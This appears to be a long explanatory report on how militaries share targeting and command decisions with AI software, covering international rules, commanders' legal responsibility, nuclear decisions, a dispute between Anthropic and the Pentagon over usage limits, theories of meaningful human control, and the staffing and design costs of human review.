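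The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, also covers more than weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments would suit a headquarters that receives ranked lists of targets, but they are not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states keep them.

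### The Geneva talks

States have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding agreement.

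A month earlier, 163 states had backed such negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a treaty. Seven countries had proposed formal negotiations without success, and no major military power led the effort.

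Even a binding agreement would probably not cover most decision-support systems. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. Someone who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Lavender produced names for officers to approve, so it falls outside the talks, however briefly the officers reviewed each name. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. China's definition is especially narrow. Its submissions to the talks propose banning only weapons that nobody can stop once started, so a system with an off switch would escape the ban.

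| Text | Legal force | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| DOD Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department | Only as part of a weapon |
| US joint targeting doctrine, as NDTV reports it | Guidance for US forces, unpublished | Covered, with a warning about over-reliance |
| UK JSP 936 | Binding within the ministry | Covered |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Covered in general terms |
| Geneva talks | Open until 2028 | Outside, if a person approves each attack |

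### What must a commander have known?

The law of war applies even when none of these texts does. A commander who orders an attack is responsible for that order. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

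The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not normally a war crime. Suppose the commander at the junction sends the drone back for a second look, her signals staff report military radio traffic from the vehicle, and she orders the strike. If the vehicle turns out to be a combine harvester, she has probably broken no law. Now suppose she has read in a test report that the software mistakes farm machinery for tanks. She orders the strike without a second look, although she has ten minutes and a drone to spare. The 85 per cent score would be a poor defence, because she had reason to doubt it and the means to check. Legally, the score is information, like a scout's report, and she still has to decide how far to believe it.

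Lawyers use "command responsibility" in a narrower sense, for a commander's liability when her subordinates commit crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, she is liable if she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish them. Protocol I phrases the knowledge test as whether she had information that should have led her to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen.

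The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander isn't liable merely for failing to seek information if nothing had put her on notice. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read "should have known" as imposing a more active duty to find out. If analysts knowingly approve names from a list without checking whether the people are civilians, and the software logs the time they spend on each, a commander who reads the log and changes nothing risks liability under either test. A commander who never opens the log has a stronger defence under the tribunal's test than under the court's. Britain has joined the court, but the United States, Israel and China have not.

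Software can't commit a crime, so command responsibility in this sense applies only through the people who use it. If a program fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no one is criminally liable, although the state may still be responsible for the harm. The UN human rights office raised accountability as a concern before the Geneva conference. One reply is that if a commander knows nobody can predict how a system will behave near civilians, using it there may already breach her duty to take precautions. The new US targeting doctrine makes US commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use.

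### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been clearest in refusing to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Their short statement included no way to verify compliance, and it didn't cover the software that informs the decision. A president could still have only minutes to decide whether to believe a software warning that 200 missiles were on the way.

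In 2022 the United States made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and Britain and France made a similar one. The first version of the Political Declaration contained the same idea, but the United States dropped it from the text that other states endorsed in November 2023.

American policy has since become less clear. In October 2024 an executive framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop. That December, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the memorandum behind the October framework and its associated guidance. The public text of the replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex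 may. The statute is therefore firmer evidence of American policy than the executive documents.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for delegating even here. In War on the Rocks in 2019, they proposed that the United States build an automated response system, because faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time. But a state whose submarines would survive a first strike can retaliate hours later, so it gains little from saving minutes. The risk from error is very large. A warning system that checks for an attack once a minute and raises a false alarm in only one of every million checks would still raise one about every 23 months.

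### A legal minimum

US law contains no comparable refusal for ordinary strikes. ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders in the field could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defensive systems. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, a supervisor on the loop becomes a rubber stamp, and that the rule would make human involvement the default.

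A five-second pause is easy to measure and hard to evade by redefining "judgement", but it is very short. At 1,000 strikes a day, the required pauses would add up to 83 minutes for an entire force. Even the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported spending on each of Lavender's targets is four times the proposed minimum. And when an enemy jams the link to a drone, nobody can intervene during the pause. ARI calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, but also the case in which errors are most dangerous, because no one can recall the weapon.

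ARI's other proposal would do more for decision support. Before signing a contract, a supplier would have to document what data it trained a system on, how the system is known to fail and what it is suitable for. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would probably do badly over Russia or Germany. A commander who knew that could give the model's scores less weight before the first strike. The document would also be relevant to judging what she should have known.

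### When the supplier sets conditions

In 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven, sought a contractual guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the company sued.

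Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. The reliability argument resembles an aircraft maker's warning not to exceed a certain speed. But an air force can ignore that warning at its own risk, while a company that controls a model may be able to stop it from working. Unlike a supplier, officers answer to a chain of command that ends with elected leaders, which is a serious objection to letting a company decide which lawful operations may go ahead.

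The June memorandum turned the objection into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though an agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as ending contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is somewhat narrower, because it applies only to a repeated pattern of conduct. It leaves open whether training a model to refuse certain requests would count as such conduct.

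The rule against unapproved changes also helps commanders, because an officer who has spent months learning when a program is unreliable would have to start again if the supplier quietly replaced it.

Anthropic objected to removing the person who makes the final decision, but Claude could still summarise intelligence or rank targets for that person. Neither side's main demand concerned these steps before approval. CSIS would go beyond contract clauses and have the military own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect it from the decisions of a company's chief executive.

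### Who is allowed to decide?

The same rule can produce different results in two armies, depending on how far senior officers trust junior ones. Mission command already lets subordinates act within limits. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, say that mission command in US doctrine depends on competent units and a shared understanding of the aim. They add the condition that much more information should flow up from the field than back down. In their fictional opening scene, a Ukrainian captain sees a single alert about an armoured column and requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters study the whole battlefield.

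Sending the captain only the information she needs protects her from overload, but it also gives power to whoever decides what she needs. Mission command expects a subordinate to depart from the plan when the situation changes, and she can't do that sensibly if the software has filtered out the evidence of that change.

British doctrine includes the same principle and tells commanders to interfere as little as possible. In *Transforming Command* (2011), Eitan Shamir compared how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command, and found a gap between doctrine and practice in each. Israel's army had a strong early tradition of improvisation by junior leaders, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, critics complained about commanders who had directed the fighting from the rear, using plasma screens.

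In the reported use of Lavender, junior officers approved strikes within limits set by their superiors, which formally resembles mission command. But they had little initiative to exercise, because they had only 20 seconds to decide and the number of acceptable civilian deaths was fixed in advance.

In China, the People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and commanders share authority with political commissars and Party committees. In a 2024 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Larry Wortzel asked whether this system is too rigid for mission command. Chinese military newspapers have also used a slogan, the "five incapables", to accuse some of the army's officers of being unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

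A leadership with such doubts has a motive to let software advise junior officers closely, or to send orders around them. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) documents Chinese strategists' interest in using AI to support and speed up command decisions. The strategists' writings describe hopes and are poor evidence of what Chinese headquarters do today. The Party's concern for control could also discourage delegation to machines, because commissars can't easily examine a neural network the way they can question an officer's loyalty.

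A military's command culture doesn't by itself determine how it develops command systems, as the war in Ukraine shows. CSIS reports that Ukraine's Delta began as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers and grew as front-line units asked for more. Russia's army has a reputation for centralisation, yet it has effectively shelved its grand command network in favour of tools that its drone units demanded. The United States, whose doctrine favours decentralisation, keeps starting with large integrating concepts and pushing them down to the troops.

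### Control moving upward

Matei and Reed warn that when AI gives senior commanders an unprecedented view of the battlefield, they may be tempted to supervise every tactical decision. Drone video had this effect before modern AI. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), P. W. Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching a live feed of a compound and then personally chose the bomb to drop on it, a decision someone far below him would normally have made. A general can watch only one feed at a time, but AI could extend the habit by monitoring hundreds and alerting him to the interesting ones.

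Aghion and Tirole's model shows what the army might gain and lose. If a commander can look properly into only one decision in ten, and her subordinates have a sound proposal nine times in ten, they in effect make 81 per cent of the decisions. If software lets her look into six in ten, their share falls to 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. Someone then has a well-informed answer in 96 per cent of cases, up from 91 per cent, so the army seems better off.

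But human subordinates, unlike software, may put in less effort when their superior keeps overruling them. Suppose they now have a sound proposal only half the time. The share of decisions in which anyone is well informed becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent, which is lower than before the software arrived. If the enemy then jams the link to headquarters, the subordinates must decide alone, and they have a sound answer half the time instead of nine times in ten.

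## Is a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in control?

The general who watched a compound for two hours and then chose the bomb plainly controlled that strike. A commander who approves the top item on a ranked list after 20 seconds has the same kind of legal authority, and the order is just as much hers. Whether she controlled the strike depends on what she could have noticed and done in those 20 seconds, and on what she had decided beforehand.

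### The case that approval is enough

Before the software makes a recommendation, the commander may have decided where it searches, what counts as a target, how confident it must be and how much civilian harm she will accept. She can refuse any recommendation, and if she accepts one she answers for the result. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, writes for the Modern War Institute that the Army keeps a human in the loop whenever autonomous systems are in use, and that the commander's decision is therefore her own. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* similarly argues that states remain responsible for autonomous weapons because a commander must authorise their use.

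Commanders have long relied on work they could not recheck. A corps commander in the Second World War who approved an artillery plan did not recalculate the ranges or question the prisoners whose accounts went into the intelligence summary, but few would say he had lost control of his corps. If approving a staff's work counts as command, approving a machine's work should too, at least when the machine is as accurate as the staff.

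Kahn (2025) adds in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces have never routinely required human control over the tools they delegate to. Her examples range from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when to release a bomb, to guidance kits that need only a set of coordinates. Her best example is the launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. Pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. In its manual, the Navy tells them to "remain out of the loop" while they monitor the launch. The pilot is still responsible, although taking control would make a crash more likely.

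Kahn warns that having a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and she does not conclude that any approval is enough. A catapult launch is also easier to delegate than a strike, because launches are much alike and the Navy can test the procedure repeatedly. Everyone on deck sees at once if a launch fails, while an army may never learn that it struck the wrong house.

Comparing the machine to a staff has a similar weakness. The corps commander had probably done staff work himself, so he knew where it tended to go wrong, and he knew which of his officers exaggerated. Hawkins observes that people who could audit a machine's output rarely work with it.

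*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She is to blame for the result, but nobody would say she controlled which side landed upwards. The case for approval likewise shows that the commander is responsible, and critics can accept that while still doubting that she was in control.

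### Too little time

The right to refuse a recommendation gives a commander little control if she can't find out in time whether to use it. Hawkins notes that faster decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand the machine's logic and more pressure to decide without understanding it. Suppose a commander receives 40 recommendations in two hours, and each takes six minutes to examine properly. She has time to examine 20 properly. If she divides her time equally among all 40, she spends three minutes on each and examines none properly, although all 40 will be logged as reviewed.

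One answer is that good judgement can be quick. The squad leader in Kirkuk needed only a moment to see that the man with the machine gun was frightened. A commander who has set careful limits has also done much of her thinking in advance. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, accepts in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles or drone swarms. He cares less about the speed than about whether the force deliberately chose to give up judgement for it.

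This is a good answer when the enemy sets the pace and the situation resembles the one the commander expected when she set the limits. It doesn't excuse haste that the headquarters itself created. Talbert imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. The crews and weapons are already in place, so refusing would waste everyone's work. "Automation momentum", a term from a white paper hosted by NATO, describes this pressure well. The design of the screen can add to it. Talbert writes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. He considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

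Plans made by human staffs can also be hard to reject. A colonel needs some courage to cancel one that 30 people have worked on all night. But a staff produces such a plan once a day, while software can present a finished strike plan every few minutes, and the commander has to be ready to reject each one.

### The same data

A commander who has only the information the machine uses may find no reason to doubt the machine, even with all the time she needs. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece on the Stanford FSI website, argues that she has handed over the mental work of acquiring and retrieving information as well as analysing it.

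A calculation shows how much an independent source is worth. The software at the road junction gives an 85 per cent chance that the vehicle is a hostile tank. Suppose her signals staff would pick up military radio traffic from 90 per cent of such tanks and from 20 per cent of other vehicles. If they hear it, the chance of a tank becomes

*(0.85 × 0.90) / (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20)*

or 96 per cent. If they hear nothing, the same calculation with 0.10 and 0.80 gives 41 per cent. If she thinks a mistaken strike is three times as bad as a successful one is good, she should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second. But this works only if the software has not already used the radio signal to reach its 85 per cent. If it has, the signals report gives her nothing new, although it will feel like confirmation. Systems that merge many sources into one picture make this mistake easy.

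A person can still read the same data differently from a machine. Talbert illustrates this, without claiming to prove it, with an exercise in which he helped to play the enemy. His side's software was monitoring a hotel's cameras and missed a man leaving by a side exit, because he had lowered his head and wore a simple disguise. The software gave that camera a low priority. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the man by his uneven walk. Independent evidence helped here too, since the analyst went back to the footage only after another sensor had suggested that the man had left.

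Depending on a single source is also an old problem. Before the strike on the school at Minab, the error was in the intelligence records, where careful human reviewers could have missed it too. Software can add uniformity, which Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call "algorithmic monoculture" in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They warn that shared AI architectures reduce the variety of thinking that helps people recognise deception and surprise. If a brigade, its division and its corps all use the same model, all three can approve a strike based on the same mistake.

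Independent evidence also has to address the right question. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates three stages in the use of such software: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. A drone crew might confirm that the man on the list has entered a particular house, but this checks only his location. If the software was wrong to classify him as a fighter, the crew's check would not reveal the error and would help the army find the wrong man.

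### Options that never appear

In Talbert's "triage trap," the software removes all but one of the plausible targets before the commander looks, so she can only approve the one that remains or do nothing. More time or more evidence about a target will not solve this problem. In automation bias, by contrast, she sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which the crews had contrary evidence in front of them and gave it too little weight. He thinks command doctrine misses the problem because it specifies who may decide and assumes that the person can see the options.

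Suppose the software generates ten plans and shows the commander three, and the best of the ten is among those three 80 per cent of the time. Even if she always chooses the best plan she is shown, she will pick the best of the ten only 80 per cent of the time. More skill or time can't raise that figure unless she asks for the other seven plans.

Somebody has to filter a commander's options. A commander who insisted on seeing all of them would decide nothing, and staffs have always discarded most ideas before the briefing. Defenders of the Israeli targeting systems make a related point. According to the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), Israeli experts said the software works at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target, which leaves people many chances to correct it.

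Later review is better at catching what the software wrongly included than what it wrongly left out. Reviewers can remove a building that shouldn't be on the list, but they are much less likely to restore an option that the software dropped, such as waiting until a family has left, because they never see it. An early stage can therefore influence the result more than a late one. An enemy can exploit this. Talbert cites public reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew the opposing side's strikes while the real weapons moved freely, and that side lost about half its forces. The reports give few details and don't establish that software chose the decoys as targets, but the same trick should work on any filter whose behavior the enemy has learned.

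A commander regains some control by asking what the software left out, but only if the software keeps the options it discarded and she has some idea of what might be missing.

### Judgement out of practice

Knowing what is missing takes experience, and routine approval may provide little of it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat build their argument on *coup d'œil*, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. He thought this ability depended partly on talent, but that officers also developed it through study, experience and practice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers who spend their careers accepting recommendations will not develop the judgement they need to reject a bad one.

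Johnson (2022) raises a similar worry in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*. He draws on John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson stresses orientation, though people usually cite Boyd to argue for speed. When people orient, they interpret what they observe through their culture, previous experience and new information, and this shapes what they notice next. Software that sorts the evidence takes over part of this step, so Johnson expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur. He also expects commanders' intuition to become more important as AI spreads, because somebody will have to deal with its surprises. If both arguments are right, armies will need this intuition most when fewer officers are acquiring it.

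Some of the evidence for this decline is weak. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report that people accept automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones, between 60 and 80 per cent of the time. They take the figure from other research, and it can't be a general rule, because both civilians and cadets followed the AI's wrong advice far less often in the aircraft-identification experiments. Research on pilots supports the general idea that unused skills fade, but nobody has measured how a commander's intuition changes over years of working with such software.

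Armies can also lose some skills without harm. Gunners no longer calculate trajectories by hand, and their commanders are no worse for it. Few officers practise command in a major war anyway, and software could let them fight hundreds of simulated battles. To build judgement from these battles, officers would have to write their own plans before seeing the machine's, because those who only approve plans mostly practise approving them.

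Loss of skill is also harder to see than the other problems because it happens slowly. Today's senior officers learned their profession without these tools. Hawkins suspects that an inexperienced leader may defer more readily than an experienced one. The right to refuse could therefore stay unchanged in doctrine for 20 years while the officers who hold it become less able to use it well.

### Tracking and tracing

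These objections describe ways to lose control but don't define it. The main philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from helping someone in the street sees a reason to act but can't respond to it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

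Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines that act together, and they set two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the whole system of people and software must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and also understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

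Suppose the commander at the junction approves the strike, the guns fire, and the vehicle turns out to have been an enemy tank. The result was right, but tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method of checking for children at a target tracks the truth only if it would report children if they were there and would not if they weren't. They also cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background.

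The software at the junction might have a similar fault. If it learned from pictures of tanks on dirt roads, it may be responding partly to the dust. It would then have given a combine harvester the same 85 per cent, and she would have approved that strike too. In that case the actual strike was not under meaningful human control by this test, even though it destroyed a tank. If a drone operator had compared every outline with pictures of local farm machinery, and would have stopped a strike on a harvester, the system as a whole, including the operator, would have responded to the difference between a tank and a harvester, even with the same software.

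The system must also respond to the commander's reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track the more distant ones. Suppose the commander orders strikes on tanks to keep a road open for people leaving the town. If a strike destroys a tank and the wreck blocks the road, the system has carried out her order exactly but defeated its purpose.

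Tracing can fail on the same strike even though the commander's name is on the approval. The engineers know that the program confuses dust with tanks, but they assume that judging each strike is the commander's job. She accepts that job but overestimates the program. Tracing requires one person who both understands the program and accepts responsibility for the strike, and here nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a very similar case. If the commander had read and understood the engineers' test report, the strike would have met the condition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that naming somebody as responsible doesn't satisfy tracing. That person needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for them to act.

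Kozlovski also finds a gap in the account, which assumes that a system can weigh the reasons and respond to the result. Sometimes the reasons don't favour one option. Firing now might save a patrol further along the road, while waiting ten minutes might spare a farmer's house, and a reasonable officer could choose either. If the software ranks "fire now" first because its scoring rule breaks ties in favour of speed, and the commander takes the ranking to mean that the reasons required it, nobody has really made the choice. The commander would also struggle to explain the choice afterwards.

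On this account, approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a person must decide shortly before each attack. In principle, a highly autonomous weapon could remain under human control if commanders understood it and used it only where it responded to the right reasons. They doubt that commanders could do this yet, and cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that place and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

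On this account, a strike could be under human control without being under the commander's, because the reasons a system tracks can be those of designers or legislators. Control also doesn't make a strike right. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon on civilians, knowing it can't distinguish them from combatants, meets both conditions and commits a crime. People can also disagree about which reasons matter and how reliably a system must respond to them. No one can rerun a real strike with a harvester in place of the tank, so an army has to estimate tracking from tests.

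### Many sound approvals

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the Israeli legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky raise a problem that would remain even if every approval passed these tests. The law of war prohibits some attacks and permits others, but generally doesn't oblige anyone to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky place great value on people's capacity to hold back when the law would allow force. Soldiers may spare an enemy out of compassion, because their leaders want reconciliation after the war, or for no clear reason. Armies have also left some lawful targets alone simply because they could not find and strike them all.

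In an essay on his work with Shany, Shereshevsky describes a gap between the most harm the law allows (the legal ceiling) and the harm forces actually cause (the operational floor). Software that finds targets faster narrows this gap. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines*, one Israeli tool produced 200 target options in seconds, work that would once have taken many analysts several weeks.

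Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a year that kill two civilians each on average, or 200 in total, and a careful commander rightly judges each strike proportionate. With software, it carries out 2,000 equally careful and lawful strikes a year, and 4,000 civilians die. The proportionality rule requires commanders to weigh the civilian harm expected from each attack against the expected military advantage, but it sets no limit on total civilian harm in a war. Each commander controlled her own strikes, but perhaps nobody decided that 4,000 deaths were acceptable.

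Shany and Shereshevsky give more weight to a single approval than many critics do. They object to fully autonomous weapons partly on grounds of human dignity, because once a machine has replaced the soldier, neither side can believe that anyone might still choose to spare a life. They write that a person using decision support usually keeps that choice. Even a constrained choice that falls short of meaningful human control could satisfy their concern about dignity. Approval can thus preserve the possibility of mercy in each case while the number of cases grows beyond what anyone intended.

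Shereshevsky concedes that when enemies who hate each other fight in dense cities, states might pursue widespread destruction even without such software, as far as human capacity allowed. That could weaken the argument about scale. Armies razed whole cities before computers existed. If an army is short of bombs rather than targets, software might also add targets without adding strikes, and a longer list could let the army choose targets with fewer civilians nearby. To find out how much difference the software makes, researchers would have to compare similar campaigns with and without it, but no two wars are similar enough to make that easy. As one legal response, he and Shany consider presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He notes that such limits might encourage a defender to hide more of its forces among civilians.

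### What control would look like from outside

An inspector visiting a headquarters can't observe tracking or tracing directly. Asking the commander whether she feels in control isn't enough, because people can feel in control when they aren't. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, therefore combined drivers' own reports with measures of their behaviour. In a headquarters, an inspector can look at at least four kinds of behaviour.

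The most informative sign of control is whether a commander's refusals track the machine's errors. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases in clear weather and 25 per cent in fog, and a headquarters works half the time in each. One commander refuses 14 per cent of recommendations in both. Another refuses 6 per cent in clear weather and 22 per cent in fog. Both refuse 14 per cent overall, but only the second seems to notice when the advice gets worse. She may just be nervous in fog and refuse the wrong recommendations, so an inspector also has to know which ones were bad. That requires honest investigation after strikes, or false recommendations planted in exercises. Refusal rates also can't reveal options that the software never showed.

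Access to independent evidence is easier to establish. The inspector can list the sources that reach the commander without passing through the software, and count how often she consults them before approving. But two sources that look separate may both draw on one old database, and a log can show that she opened the drone video but not whether she looked for anything in it.

A commander's ability to postpone a strike is worth checking separately from her ability to refuse one, because an uncertain commander often needs a few more minutes to decide. An inspector could ask how often she has postponed a strike and what happened to her afterwards. If she never postpones, she may have had no reason to, or she may have learned that her superiors dislike delay. If she often postpones, she may be avoiding responsibility. In air defence there may be no time to postpone, in which case her control depends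 on the limits she set beforehand.

A commander who cannot plan without the system has little basis for questioning its advice. An army can test this ability by switching the software off during an exercise and seeing whether the staff still find the main threat and produce a workable plan. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want armed forces to keep such an "analogue fallback". A staff may do badly in the test only because the army has cut the posts that the old methods required. Even a commander who plans well without the software may defer to it once it is switched back on.

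A headquarters could do well on all four and still strike far more targets than its leaders intended. The inspector would discover this only by asking who decided how many strikes there should be.

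## Which designs for shared authority keep human judgment, and what do they cost?

When a headquarters shares decisions with software, people can still exercise judgement by setting limits before the software starts, approving each action, supervising with a veto, or auditing the results afterwards. Most real systems combine several of these methods. Each has its own drawbacks, which differ most when the enemy cuts the radio link.

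| Where people act | Speed | Staffing | Typical failure | When communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Machine speed | Experts and testers before the operation, few people during it | The limits don't fit what happens | The software continues within its limits |
| Approving each action | As fast as the reviewers | Grows with the number of recommendations | Approval becomes a habit | Action stops, unless the approver is on the spot |
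| Supervising with a veto | Machine speed, plus the time allowed for a veto | One person can watch several systems | The supervisor notices too late | The software acts unsupervised, or stops if its designers provided for that |
| Auditing afterwards | Machine speed | Investigators, who can work later | The harm has already happened | Action continues, and records may be lost |

Limits keep some human judgement in force at machine speed and without a radio link, but they depend on the foresight of the people who set them. The Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles contributed to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003. Narrower criteria might have saved the crew, but they might also have let through a real missile of an unexpected type.

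Approval has the opposite weakness. In the convoy example, if a distant headquarters must approve every shot, the guns can't fire when the link fails. An army can avoid this by letting someone at each gun approve shots, but it then has to train many more people to make the decision.

A supervisor with a veto can watch several systems, but research on automation suggests she may miss actions she should stop. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an "automation conundrum", in which people become less able to take over as automation does more and becomes more reliable. They turn to other work, which automation is often meant to free them to do, and are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous. A clearer display helps only once something has drawn their attention to it. Suppose ten systems each propose an action every five minutes and carry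 it out 30 seconds later unless the supervisor objects. She has an average of 30 seconds for each proposal, but only ten seconds for each if three arrive together.

An audit can't help the people a machine has already wrongly struck, but it can improve the limits for the next case. The essay in War on the Rocks gives the example of the mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't do that if nobody can trace how software reached its recommendation, so the system must be designed to keep those records. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, wants after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. The boards can investigate only failures that somebody has noticed, so an army should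 also check a random sample of decisions. Even then, if 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no wrong ones about 13 per cent of the time.

### How many people does review take?

Suppose software gives each of two headquarters 50 recommendations a day, and each recommendation needs 30 minutes of review. The first headquarters spends the full 30 minutes on each, which takes 25 hours of work a day, or four people on eight-hour shifts. The second spends 20 seconds on each, so one person can get through all 50 in about 17 minutes. Both could truthfully report that a human had approved every recommendation.

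Four reviewers supply 32 hours a day, or 1,920 minutes. If their number stays the same, the time for each recommendation falls as the software produces more:

| Recommendations a day | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 50 | 38 minutes |
| 64 | 30 minutes |
| 200 | Under 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| 5,760 | 20 seconds |

If the headquarters keeps its four posts when a new version of the software finds more targets, scrutiny declines without anyone deciding that it should. The daily average also understates the workload in the busiest hours. If 25 of the 50 recommendations arrive within two hours and can't wait, reviewing them properly takes 12.5 hours of work, so seven people are needed at once.

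Still, careful review takes little labour compared with what the software saves. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations a day would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour days. Maven reportedly let 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000, so an army could add 63 reviewers and keep most of its savings, provided that it could find enough qualified people and could still strike the targets half an hour later. Central Command instead left its civilian-harm team with one person, who could review 16 targets a day at 30 minutes each.

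Less scrutiny doesn't always lead to more approvals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, notes that people relied more on automation under time pressure in some experiments and less in others. A hurried officer might refuse everything she can't check, and the army would lose good recommendations along with bad ones.

### Authority that shifts with the situation

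A fixed division of work between people and machines may demand too much of people in a crisis and too little on a quiet day. Adaptive automation changes that division as conditions change. Strictly, the term applies when the system makes the change, and researchers call the automation adaptable when a person does. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* lists possible triggers, including critical events and the operator's performance or physiology. A ship's software might take over tracking merchant vessels when a missile appears, when the operator starts missing contacts, or when her heart rate suggests she is overloaded.

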